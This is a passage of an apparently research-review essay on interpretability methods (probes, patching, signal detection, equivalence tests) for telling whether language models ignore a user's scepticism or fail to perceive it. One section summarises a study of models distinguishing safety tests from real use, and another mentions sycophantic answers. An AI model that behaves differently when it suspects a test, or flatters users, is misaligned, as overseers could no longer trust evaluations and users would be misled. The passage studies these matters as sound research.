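| Weak decodability | A linear probe predicts the signal on new examples of the kind it was trained on | The probe separates new prompts written in the same way as the training prompts |
| Strong decodability | The same probe, without retraining, stays correct when a researcher changes the part of the input that determines the signal | The probe's output changes when the user accepts the science instead of doubting it, even if the vocabulary stays the same |
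| Steerability | Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction changes the output as a real change in the input would | A neutral prompt with the shift gets the answer that a sceptic would get |

To test steerability, a researcher who wants to change the probe's output by Δ replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + (Δ/‖w‖²) w

Since w·w = ‖w‖², the probe's total rises by exactly Δ. The model then continues from h′, and the researcher compares its output with its output for an input where the signal really differs.

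The signal in the robot study was how much of a task remained. A probe on the first layer of the model's language component predicted it with an R² of 0.95, accounting for 95% of the variation. Bhardwaj and colleagues then changed the instruction from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple on it, while the robot in the images still moved the pear. The probe's output hardly changed. The probe had probably estimated progress from the images alone, so its high score showed only weak decodability.

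They retrained a probe at a later layer and included examples with swapped instructions, labelled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, although its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but a probe could pass by detecting that the instruction doesn't match the scene.

The steering test shifted the first-layer hidden states to indicate 20% more progress. Probes at later layers detected no change, and the robot did not move on to the actions of a later stage. The shift used the direction from the probe that had ignored the instruction, so the result does not show whether the retrained probe's direction would have worked better.

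Steerability is also a weak test when behaviour is robust. If a model gives sceptical and neutral users the same answer, a real change in the user's attitude doesn't change the output. A steering shift that has no effect on the output therefore matches the real change, so even an irrelevant direction would pass. The test needs a second task whose answer should depend on the user's scepticism, such as reporting what the user believes.

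### Correct information and wrong answers

A probe can also keep working when the model can no longer report the signal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested whether open-weight models can tell a safety test from real use. On one set of questions, Gemma-2-9B was right 57.5% of the time. After rewrites that were meant to preserve each question's meaning, its accuracy fell to 33.8%, worse than guessing. A linear probe trained on the original questions still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every set of rewrites. Judged by its answers, the model did not perceive the distinction, even though its hidden states encoded it.

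The probe may still have relied on something simpler than the difference between a test and real use. The rewrites kept the content, so any difference in subject matter between the two kinds of question would have remained. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues varied the format separately from the purpose, so that a real request could look like a benchmark question. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC was then 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts, which suggests that its earlier answers had mostly followed the format. The type of probe also mattered, since one that used only the difference between the two groups' averages reached at most 0.86 in any model.

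They also looked for evidence that the models use the signal the probe detects. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at three layers changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random shifts did not. In Gemma-2-9B, they shifted one layer at a time and saw almost no effect. The causal evidence is therefore weakest for the model whose answers broke down while the probe kept working.

Laubrock's study helps to locate such failures by separating *encoding*, in which the model turns the text into hidden states, from *readout*, in which it turns the hidden states into an answer. No later stage can recover a signal lost in encoding, but when readout fails, the hidden states still contain the signal and the model either doesn't use it or uses it wrongly.

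The clearest test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B were fine-tuned, probes identified the true statements perfectly, but the models' own preferences for "True" over "False" were equivalent to AUROCs of only 0.71 and 0.27. After supervised fine-tuning, these AUROCs rose to 0.99 and 1.00, while the probes stayed perfect.

Both models had answered "False" almost every time before fine-tuning, but this bias cannot explain the 0.27, because it shifts every statement's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Apertus usually gave true statements a lower score for "True" than false ones, probably because it judged whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". A probe that Laubrock trained on statements without negation also ranked the negated ones the wrong way round.

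Laubrock then copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the original ones. At the sixteenth of 32 layers, copying only the states of the tokens after the statement was enough to repair both models' answers. This suggests that fine-tuning changed readout, because the statement's own hidden states still came from the original model. In OLMo 2, however, copying just the statement's states at layer 12 produced 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model encoded the statement. A perfect probe score before fine-tuning therefore did not mean that the rest of the model could already use the encoding.

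### What the scores for Llama and Qwen support

Cheon's probes on Llama and Qwen meet the standard for weak decodability. The scores do not show that the same probes would follow the user's attitude if the vocabulary stayed constant, or that the directions the probes found affect the answers. Cheon's patching experiment was inconclusive and covered only Llama, so there is no causal test for Qwen.

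The changes in their answers already show that both models detect the remark. An expression of concern changed the answers very little, so the models respond to something more specific than the user having an attitude, though it could still be a word such as "hoax". *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that the heads that most influenced sycophantic answers attended especially to expressions of user doubt. Similar heads in Llama could also pass information about doubt to the answer, with the opposite effect on what the model asserts.

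Llama's firmer answers fit the label "active", but it is less clear whether Qwen's do. Qwen's softer tone suggests that it registers the doubt, but one part of the network could soften the tone in response to sceptical wording without the signal reaching the part that retrieves the scientific facts. Qwen's position would then be steady for the reason Cheon gives for Mistral, even though the probe scores 100%.

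## How have researchers separated robustness from failure to notice?

Luo and colleagues, unlike Cheon, tested perception directly in their study of frustrated speech. They played the same recordings twice to eight audio language models, which take sound as input instead of a transcript. Each model had to answer the question in the recording one time and label the speaker's tone the other time.

### Four recordings of each question

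The questions came from four benchmarks covering academic knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following. A language model turned each question into a spoken script, then rewrote the script to sound impatient without changing the task. One rewritten maths problem begins "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully". A speech synthesiser read each script once in a neutral voice and once in a frustrated voice, using the same speaker for all four recordings of a question.

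| | Neutral voice | Frustrated voice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | No frustration | Frustration only in the voice |
| Frustrated wording | Frustration only in the words | Frustration in both |

This 2 × 2 design separates the two signals, because recordings in the same row differ only in the voice. Luo and colleagues began with 400 tasks and dropped 47 whose rewrites had lost part of the question, such as the answer options, since that loss alone could have made a model do worse on the frustrated version. This left 353 tasks and 1,412 recordings.

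### Was the frustration audible?

The researchers had instructed the synthesiser to sound "strongly frustrated", but it might not have done so. To check, they ran two speech-emotion recognisers, programs trained to detect emotion in a voice. One rated the frustrated voice as more aroused than the neutral voice in 76% of pairs, though the average difference was small. The other assigns named emotions, and its top label was "neutral" for 82% of the recordings with a frustrated voice.

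Ten people also listened to 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks, all with neutral wording. They labelled 56% of the frustrated-voice excerpts as frustrated, but also 25% of the neutral-voice ones, so 65.3% of their judgments were correct. Nine of the ten did better than chance. People can therefore hear the frustration, but it is faint, so the study's results apply only to mild frustration.

As a positive control, the models labelled recordings of actors speaking emotionally neutral sentences either calmly or with strong anger. Seven of the eight models labelled 73–100% of the angry recordings as frustrated, and no model gave that label to a calm one. The tone question therefore works when the emotion is strong, but this control cannot show whether it would also reveal that a model detects mild frustration. Testing that would require a control with a similarly mild signal.

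### Four regimes

Luo and colleagues measure perception by how much a signal raises the percentage of recordings that a model labels "frustrated". For the voice, they average this increase over the two kinds of wording:

S_voice = ½ [(p_voice only − p_neither) + (p_both − p_words only)]

Each p is the percentage of "frustrated" labels for one of the four kinds of recording. A model counts as perceiving the signal if S is above 10 percentage points. As before, its behaviour counts as changed if accuracy shifts by more than 5 points and the confidence interval excludes zero. The shift is measured here from accuracy on the fully neutral recordings. Together, the two criteria define four regimes.

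| | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal perceived | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| Signal not perceived | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

The 10-point threshold is based on the human listeners' results. The nine who beat chance had differences of 26 to 38 points, and the tenth had a difference of 8. The exact threshold hardly matters for the models, because their differences never exceeded 3.4 points for the voice or fell below 40 for the wording.

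Genuine robustness corresponds to active robustness. Unperceived invariance is a weaker claim than accidental robustness, Cheon's label for Mistral, because it does not explain why the behaviour stayed the same. A model that missed the frustration might have answered just as well if it had noticed.

### Steady answers to both signals

The table shows how each signal changed accuracy on the tasks, in percentage points, and how often the models used the label "frustrated".

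| Model | Accuracy change, voice | Accuracy change, words | Labelled frustrated, voice only | Labelled frustrated, words only | Labelled frustrated, acted anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8% | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +3.0 | +1.0 | 1.1% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −0.9 | −0.1 | 1.6% | 60.2% | 95.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | +7.7 | +2.6 | 1.7% | 64.3% | 94.8% |
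| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −2.6 | −3.9 | 0.5% | 65.7% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +1.0 | −0.7 | 0.0% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0% | 39.9% | 72.6% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | −2.0 | −0.2 | 3.1% | 66.9% | 96.9% |

Seven of the eight models look equally robust to both signals when judged by accuracy alone. However, all eight perceived the frustrated wording, and none perceived the frustrated voice. Luo and colleagues therefore classify the steady accuracy of all eight models under frustrated wording as genuine robustness, and that of seven models under the frustrated voice as unperceived invariance.

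The instructions for the tone question were to ignore the words and judge only the voice. A model that answered "frustrated" when only the words were frustrated was wrong about the voice. But this mistake is good evidence that it detected the frustrated wording, because it rarely gave that answer when the words were neutral. The human listeners were much better at ignoring the words. On the short excerpts, frustrated wording raised their share of "frustrated" answers by 13 percentage points, compared with 42 to 60 for the models.

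The evidence that accuracy stayed the same is weaker than it looks in the table. The 95% interval for the voice's effect lies entirely within 5 points of zero for only three of the seven models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, it runs from −0.1 to +6.2, so the data can't rule out an effect above the study's 5-point threshold. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if gains and losses cancel.

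The exception was MiMo-V2.6-Flash, whose accuracy rose by 7.7 points (interval 3.0 to 12.2) with the frustrated voice, although it almost never reported the frustration. Its answer went from wrong to right on 36 tasks and from right to wrong on 13. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, and the gain remained significant after a correction for 24 tests, but it disappeared when the wording also expressed frustration.

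A signal can affect a model's behaviour even when the model fails to report it. But frustration itself might not have caused the effect. The frustrated voice usually spoke faster and at a slightly higher pitch, and the model may have processed those recordings better.

### Never encoded, or lost on the way

Luo and colleagues' linear probes on the two open-weight models show where the signal from the voice weakens. In an audio model, an encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a language model then processes them. The researchers measured how often each probe scored the frustrated recording of a question higher than the neutral one.

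The frustrated recording was shorter for 234 of the 353 questions, so a probe that always picked the shorter recording would have been right 66% of the time. To remove this advantage, they computed accuracy separately for questions where the frustrated recording was shorter and where it was longer, then averaged the two:

A = ½ (A_shorter + A_longer)

A probe that uses only length is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so it scores 0.5.

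| Where the probe read | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiMo-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer of the audio encoder | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Middle layer of the language model, averaged over the audio | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Last layer of the language model, where the answer begins | 0.61 | 0.54 |

"Failed to perceive" can therefore mean that a model never encoded the signal, or that it encoded the signal but lost it before answering. The largest drop in MiMo-Audio comes where the model compresses the sound into a small set of codes for the language model. A developer who wants it to respond to a frustrated voice might have to change those codes. If the signal had reached the language model clearly, more training on how to use it might be enough.

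The loss is less clear in Qwen2.5-Omni. Its score where the answer begins is 0.61, with a confidence interval (0.56 to 0.67) that overlaps the encoder's. Some of the signal reaches that point, but the model labelled none of the 353 frustrated-voice recordings as frustrated.

A probe on 18 simple acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness, also scored 0.67, so the encoders may contain little more than these properties. To check whether this was also true of the language models, Luo and colleagues removed from the hidden states everything that the 18 measurements and the length could predict. Probes on the middle layers then scored 0.66 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.59 for MiMo-Audio, so both language models encode something more about the voice.

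Before the removal, MiMo-Audio's score at this layer was 0.54, with an interval that included chance. Removing unrelated variation between the recordings apparently made the remaining signal easier to find. It would have been wrong to conclude from the original probe that the middle layer had lost information about the voice.

### Does a model that answers "neutral" hear no difference?

A model might detect that a voice sounds irritated but answer "neutral" unless the evidence is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates *sensitivity* from *response bias*. Sensitivity is how well an observer can distinguish signal from no signal, and response bias is the observer's tendency to favour one answer whether or not the signal is present.

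In the simplest model, each recording gives the observer some amount of evidence for frustration. The amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero for neutral voices and on d′ for frustrated ones. The observer answers "frustrated" when the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion. If H is the share of frustrated voices labelled frustrated (hits) and F is the share of neutral voices labelled frustrated (false alarms), then

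d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is d′, and bias is c, which is positive when the observer favours "neutral". The human listeners had H = 0.558 and F = 0.252, so z(H) = 0.15 and z(F) = −0.67. This gives a d′ of about 0.81 and a c of about 0.26, a mild preference for "neutral".

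An observer that was equally sensitive to frustration but far more cautious about reporting it could seem unable to detect it. If it labelled only 0.3% of neutral voices as frustrated, it would label only 2.6% of frustrated voices that way. The low rates in the table alone therefore don't show that the models can't distinguish frustrated voices from neutral ones.

For some of the models, the false alarms help to separate low sensitivity from bias. MiMo-Audio labelled 2.5% of the fully neutral recordings as frustrated. If it were as sensitive as the listeners, it would have labelled about 12.5% of the frustrated voices that way. It labelled only 3.1%, which points to lower sensitivity as well as a bias. Muse Spark labelled no recording with neutral wording as frustrated, so its labels provide almost no information about its sensitivity to the voice.

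Luo and colleagues ran two further tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 100 questions each. In one, the models could label each recording neutral, frustrated, angry, sad or happy. They labelled at most 2% of the recordings frustrated, angry or sad, so they were not merely avoiding the word "frustrated". They could still have been biased towards "neutral".

The other test addresses that reluctance by playing both recordings of a question and asking which sounds more frustrated, so the model doesn't have to decide whether either voice is frustrated enough to deserve the label. An observer with the listeners' sensitivity (d′ = 0.81) and no preference for either position would be right 72% of the time (Φ(d′/√2)). Gemini was right 50% of the time and MiMo 53%.

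However, Gemini chose the second recording in 94% of trials and MiMo in 77%. Such a strong preference makes sensitivity hard to detect from accuracy. If Gemini were as sensitive as the listeners but kept the same preference, it would be right only about 55% of the time, which is inside its confidence interval of 40% to 60%. The same calculation gives MiMo about 66%, just above its interval of 43% to 63%. The paired test is therefore modest evidence that MiMo is less sensitive than people to the frustrated voice, but it doesn't show whether Gemini is.

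When the words already expressed frustration, a frustrated voice raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rate of "frustrated" labels from 60.2% to 66.1%, compared with a rise from 0.8% to 1.6% when the words were neutral. The model's hidden states must therefore encode the voice to some extent. Luo and colleagues suggest that models use the voice once the words make frustration a possibility.

A fixed criterion could produce the same pattern. When the words are neutral, the evidence is usually so far below the criterion that a small contribution from the voice rarely changes the label. When the words are frustrated, many recordings are close to the criterion, so the same contribution changes more labels. The voice's effect, in d′ units, is about 0.16 with frustrated words and 0.27 with neutral ones. The second figure is imprecise because it depends on fewer than ten "frustrated" labels, but these results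 can be explained without assuming that the words amplify the voice's effect.

### People who deny seeing an object

Psychologists face a similar problem with inattentional blindness, in which people who are busy with a task fail to report an object in plain view. In one study, about half the viewers counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers often ask afterwards whether people noticed anything unusual, and some have taken "no" to mean they saw nothing.

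In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who report not noticing something have failed to perceive it. They ran five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared for a fifth of a second. Of 374 participants, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked whether the line had been on the left or the right, 63.6% of these 107 answered correctly (d′ = 0.51).

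Other participants saw no extra object but answered the same question about noticing, which provided a false-alarm rate. In the largest experiment, 71% of those shown an object said they had noticed something, compared with 7% of those shown nothing, which gives a bias towards saying "no" (c = 0.45). The object in that experiment moved across the screen for five seconds, and people who denied noticing it still did slightly better than chance on its colour and shape, but not on its location.

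One peer reviewer of Nartker and colleagues' paper argued that the correction was small. In the red-line experiment, 39 of the 107 people counted as blind to the line chose the wrong side, so about 39 others probably chose the right side by luck. That leaves 29 who had some information about the line, and reclassifying them would lower the rate of blindness only from 29% to 21%. Another reviewer objected that a correct guess might reflect unconscious processing rather than seeing. Nartker and colleagues replied that perception comes in degrees, which d′ measures better than a count of people who did or did not see the line.

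This dispute is mostly about conscious awareness. In the operational sense used for models, the people who denied noticing the line did, as a group, perceive it weakly. Their answers show why one yes-or-no question can underestimate perception. Researchers can also test a model far more thoroughly than a person, because they can surprise each person only once but can play thousands of recordings to a model with no memory of earlier trials.

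### When the signal should change the answer

A frustrated voice should not change a model's answer to a maths problem, but in other cases an unchanged answer is a failure. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested audio models on requests spoken in a child's voice, such as how to use a power drill. The model should acknowledge that the speaker is a child and suggest asking an adult.

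Wang and colleagues distinguish three reasons for an inappropriate response. In a *perception bottleneck*, the model misses the cue. In a *grounding gap*, it can recognise the cue but does not act on it. In a *knowledge gap*, it would respond inappropriately even if the cue were written out. To tell these cases apart, they ask the model directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker is a child or an adult. Separately, they add a sentence such as "The speaker is a child" to the request.

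Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of its responses. Gemini-3-Pro recognised the child's voice in 83.1% of cases and responded appropriately in 39.5%, but it responded appropriately in 85.0% when the cue was in writing. Both results suggest a grounding gap. When an angry speaker asked about a dangerous tool, stating the emotion in writing raised Gemini's rate of appropriate responses only from 16.3% to 32.0%, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of that failure to a knowledge gap.

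The written cue is a useful addition to Luo and colleagues' design because it shows how a model behaves when it certainly has the information. But the recognition scores have the same weakness as the frustration labels. Kimi-Audio recognised only 1.3% of the children's voices, while random guessing between "child" and "adult" would be right about half the time, so it may have answered "adult" almost regardless of the voice. The low score could therefore reflect a strong bias as well as difficulty telling the voices apart, and the main results don't include the false-alarm rate for adult voices, which would separate the two.

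*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests whether audio changes a voice agent's actions more than it changes those of a system that only reads a transcript, instead of relying on whether the agent recognises a cue when asked. Of 23 agents, 11 passed. Five that recognised at least half of the audible cues when asked did not pass, while three that recognised fewer did. Failing to recognise cues when asked was therefore not a reliable sign that an agent ignored the sound.

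### Comparing answers with the model's own perception

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, measure whether a model's answer follows what the model itself perceived. They show a vision-language model two versions of an image, such as a pig and the same pig with an extra leg, and ask the same question about both. In a separate request, the model draws a box around every leg. Their measure counts only pairs in which the boxes differ:

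USE = P(answers differ | boxes differ)

The measure excludes pairs where the model's boxes show no difference, so it does not count failing to notice a change as failing to use it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.2% on pairs where the second image had an object removed and the question was whether that object was present. It scored only 10.9% on familiar things edited to look unusual, such as by adding a leg. Its boxes showed the extra leg, but its answer usually stayed at the familiar number.

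The picture of a pig triggered the familiar answer. The model gave the familiar number for 75.9% of the edited images, but only 16.6% of the time when it had no image. A simpler control would have been misleading, because replacing the edited image with a plain grey one changed 94.6% of the answers, which seems to show that the model relies on the image.

This measure would have almost no pairs to count for the frustrated voice, because the models labelled nearly all recordings with neutral wording as neutral. It therefore could not show whether their answers would stay the same if they did perceive a frustrated voice. The frustrated wording would give many pairs, and a low score would be desirable there, since the tone of a question should not change the answer.

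A high score does not prove that the answer depends on the boxes, since the model could derive each from the image separately. Ding and colleagues therefore also put the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question, which raised the score on the unusual images from 10.9% to 60.9%. The model could use what it had perceived once it was given as text, although it then also repeated any mistakes in the boxes.

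## What evidence would decide between understanding and failure to perceive?

The audio and vision studies separated models that miss a signal from models that perceive it but don't act on it. When a signal should not affect the answer, ignoring it can be either a fault or good judgement. An unchanged answer to a sceptical user therefore has four possible explanations:

- *No usable code*: the hidden states do not contain the user's doubt in a form that later layers can use.
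- *Unrecognised*: the model uses some trace of the doubt without connecting it to what it means. It might register an unusual word, for example, but not treat the user as sceptical.
- *Disconnected*: the model recognises the doubt, but this does not reach the part of the computation that decides the answer.
- *Set aside*: the model recognises the doubt and leaves it out because it has no bearing on the question.

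A disconnected model perceives the doubt, so it counts as actively robust by the definition used so far. But it would ignore the doubt even when the doubt mattered. The table shows what each explanation predicts in six tests. The *report* is the model's answer to a question about the user's attitude.

| Test | No usable code | Unrecognised | Disconnected | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence test on the climate answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
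| Question about the user, added after the prompt | Report at chance | Report at chance, though questions about wording may succeed | Correct report | Correct report |
| Stronger remark | Report at chance up to some strength, where the climate answer may also start to move | As for no usable code | Report improves, climate answer stays | Report improves, climate answer stays |
| Task where the attitude matters | No change | No fitting change | Little or no change | Fitting change |
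| Patching, scored on the report and on that task | Neither changes | Neither changes in a fitting way | Report changes, task does not | Both change |
| Stronger signal inside the model | No specific effect | Climate answer may move without a correct report | Climate answer moves only if the boost gets past the gap | Report becomes more confident, climate answer stays |

### Show that the answer stays the same

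Researchers often conclude that nothing changed because they found no significant difference. But as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough evaluation cannot detect anything. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin m, the smallest change that would matter, and then tries to reject two possibilities about the true difference d:

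d ≤ −m and d ≥ m

This method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both means that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −m and m.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used TOST to compare sound-quality ratings for two language models on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The average difference was 0.115 and its standard error was 0.069, so the interval was

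0.115 ± 1.645 × 0.069, or 0.002 to 0.229

which is inside the margin. With a quarter as many ratings, the standard error would double and the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.34. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the ratings would not show equivalence either.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean puzzles. Four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the study's margin of 10.

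The equivalence margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models in one group were equivalent and chose a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between that group and another was 30–48 points. It also repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences between items don't add noise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared scores for the same text segments under two conditions. Similarly, a study of scepticism can ask every question with and without the remark.

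Researchers should also test each type of question separately, because opposite changes can cancel. When Cheon asked Llama about vaccines, scepticism raised consensus assertion by 0.049 on factual questions and lowered it by 0.050 on myths. With equal weights, these changes would average to almost zero.

### Ask the model about the user

Suppose a prompt contains a sceptical remark and a question about the climate. In one run, the model answers the question. In another, the same text continues with a request to say whether the user accepts the science, doubts it or has expressed no view.

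Llama, Qwen and Mistral are decoder-only models, in which a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden states of the text before the added request are therefore the same in both runs, apart from rounding. Since the request is the same for every user, the model can only tell a sceptical user from a neutral one by using those earlier states. If it does so reliably, the original run also held the information in a form that the rest of the model can use. This conclusion is stronger than what the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues guarantees, and it holds whether or not the information is encoded linearly.

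Luo and colleagues put their instruction to judge the tone of voice in the system prompt, before the recording, and used the same prompt when they trained their linear probes. The language model's hidden states for the recording could therefore depend on the instruction. Their results show what the models encode when instructed to judge tone, which may differ from what they encode when solving a maths problem. Placing the tone question after the recording would remove this uncertainty.

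The model should report the attitude before it answers the climate question, because otherwise it might infer the attitude from its own reply. Every version of the prompt should also list the same answer options. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found that printing the correct label in only one version inflated the study's main effect by 26%. Some neutral prompts should contain words such as "hoax" without expressing doubt, because a model could otherwise succeed by spotting those words.

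A wrong report is weaker evidence than a correct one. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007), even though linear probes detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated its strength. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Reporting a change to one's own computation is harder than reporting a user's remark, but in both tasks, scoring only the chosen answer can miss evidence that the model detected the signal. Researchers should also compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option.

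### Could the model have worked it out only when asked?

A correct report shows that the model can recognise the doubt, but the model may have recognised it only after reading the request for a report. G. and Lindsey (2026) found a case of this kind in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B an open-ended prompt, such as one asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The model seems to decide by comparing the answer with a plan stored at the tokens of the user's request.

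To test this, G. and Lindsey replaced the information that later tokens could read from the request with information from a request about haggis. The model then wrongly concluded that someone else had written its opening words. This happened in all eight subject areas they tried. The effect appeared even when they made the replacement only after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

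Llama also recognises its own text in that it is more confident about the next word when continuing its own writing than when continuing another model's. G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal measure of how surprising the text is, which played no role in the verdict. A model can therefore react to something through one mechanism and report it through another.

Mazaheri studied what changes inside a model when a task requires a piece of information. Qwen3.6-27B was given the same passage with different instructions, some of which depended on the passage's language. At the last token before the answer, a single linear classifier identified the language 58% of the time when the task did not require it and 81% of the time when the model had to name it. With shuffled labels, the classifier's accuracy was 9%.

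Mazaheri then copied the output of one attention layer from a run on a passage in another language. The effect on the model's ranking of that language's name, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 16.5 times as large when the task needed the language. Attention therefore brought much more information about the language to the last token when the task needed it.

A model may set a user's doubt aside in the same way. It could leave the information at the words where the user expressed the doubt, without having to suppress it. Some disconnected models would also leave the information there, so the two explanations may look identical in the original run. They differ in what happens when the doubt becomes relevant.

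### Make the remark stronger

A researcher can write remarks that range from a hint of doubt to a flat denial, and measure the report and the climate answer at each strength. If the report is correct even for the mildest remark and the climate answer never changes, the answer's steadiness doesn't depend on the model missing the signal. If both start to change at the same strength, the model was probably steady only because it hadn't noticed the weaker remarks.

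A study has to test a wide enough range of vocal strength to find the point at which models label a voice frustrated. Luo and colleagues grouped their questions by how much the frustrated voice raised a score for vocal arousal. When the words were neutral, the models' labels hardly changed even for the most aroused voices. When the words were also frustrated, the voice added more "frustrated" labels in the most aroused quarter than in the least aroused one, by 13.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. With neutral words, the study would have needed a still stronger voice to find the point at which the models' labels change.

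The strongest remark also serves as a positive control. If a model cannot report the attitude of a user who flatly denies that humans are warming the planet, the question or its scoring is probably at fault. But people who express strong doubt often give reasons, and the model may respond to those reasons rather than to the user's attitude. The remarks should therefore vary in conviction without adding claims. Equally strong expressions of concern would show whether any change in the model's response is specific to doubt.

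### Make the attitude matter

The user's doubt has no bearing on what warmed the planet, but it matters if the user asks which of two leaflets to read first. One answers common doubts about climate science, and the other explains how households can cut emissions. A model that had set the doubt aside when answering the factual question should recommend the first leaflet more often to sceptical users than to worried ones, while still giving both groups the same facts. A disconnected model would correctly report the doubt but recommend the same leaflet to everyone.

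*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) gives an apparent example of this. A user had told a model which activities worked with her child. When asked which one the child could not stick with, the model correctly chose picture books ten times out of ten. When asked which activity least belonged in a plan for the child, it chose bedtime picture books only twice in ten tries. This result comes from repeating a single question, and guessing among its four options would also give two or three correct answers. The second question also required the model to judge which activity was least suitable, so faulty reasoning could explain the result.

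Such failures can occur even when the signal is the instruction itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in a robot's instructions, but the robot wrongly reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. Yet a linear probe trained on examples with swapped instructions could detect the change inside the same model.

A model may also fail the leaflet task because it cannot match leaflets to readers. Researchers can check this by telling it outright that the user doubts climate science. If it still recommends the same leaflet to everyone, the task is too hard to show whether it detected the doubt.

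### Patch the whole hidden state

Activation patching can show where a model carries the user's doubt by copying activations from a sceptical prompt into a neutral one of the same length. Copying whole states moves everything they contain, so the method works for an onion code or an XOR code as well as for a linear code.

But patching needs an output that depends on the signal. The recovery measure of Chen and colleagues divides by the difference between the two runs, which is only 0.002 for Mistral's climate answers. A random fluctuation of 0.004 would count as 200% recovery, and if the answer did not change at all, the measure would divide by zero. Testing whether the patched states carry the doubt therefore requires the report or the leaflet task, provided the model can do them, because the climate answer cannot show it.

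The report should have more than two options. Suppose the unpatched user is worried, the patched states come from a doubtful user, and the model can choose "worried", "doubtful", "bored" or "amused". If patching merely damages the model and makes it guess, "doubtful" will rise from about 0% to 25%, which looks like an effect. Mazaheri avoided this problem by computing

effect = P(answer from the copied run) − average P(other wrong answers)

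The other wrong answers here are "bored" and "amused". Guessing also produces each of them 25% of the time, so the effect is zero. Mazaheri had earlier compared patched with unpatched runs and got six false positives.

The choice of tokens determines what a patch can show. Replacing the states of every token at one layer just recreates the sceptical run from that layer onwards. A more useful experiment replaces only the states of tokens between the remark and the added request. If the report then changes to "doubtful", the original run had already carried the doubt beyond the remark, in a form the model can read. If the report changes only when the remark itself is patched, the model may not process the doubt further until someone asks.

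A weak patching effect does not prove that the model lacks the information. As Mazaheri explains, patching can destroy a fragile encoding, and later layers can overwrite a copied value before it reaches the output. The model's report could also depend on several copies of the information, only some of which the patch replaced.

### Strengthen the signal inside the model

The remaining test asks whether the climate answer would change if the model registered the doubt more strongly. Let h₀ be a hidden state from the neutral prompt and h₁ the matching state from the sceptical one. A researcher replaces the state with

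h′ = h₀ + α(h₁ − h₀)

Setting α = 0 leaves the neutral state unchanged, α = 1 is ordinary patching, and α = 2 doubles the change that patching makes to the neutral state. Unlike using a stronger remark, increasing α adds no new arguments to the prompt.

The researcher raises α while tracking the report and the climate answer. If the report becomes more confident and the climate answer stays within the margin, a weak signal doesn't explain the steadiness. If the model begins to hedge its climate answer, it was apparently steady before because too little of the doubt reached the decision.

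Large shifts can also damage the model in ways unrelated to scepticism. When Cheon injected a signal into Llama as a positive control, the signal had no effect up to moderate strength and only a small effect at full strength. Cheon notes that stronger interventions of this kind degrade a model's text. The test therefore needs random shifts of the same length for comparison, and unrelated questions to check that the model still works normally.

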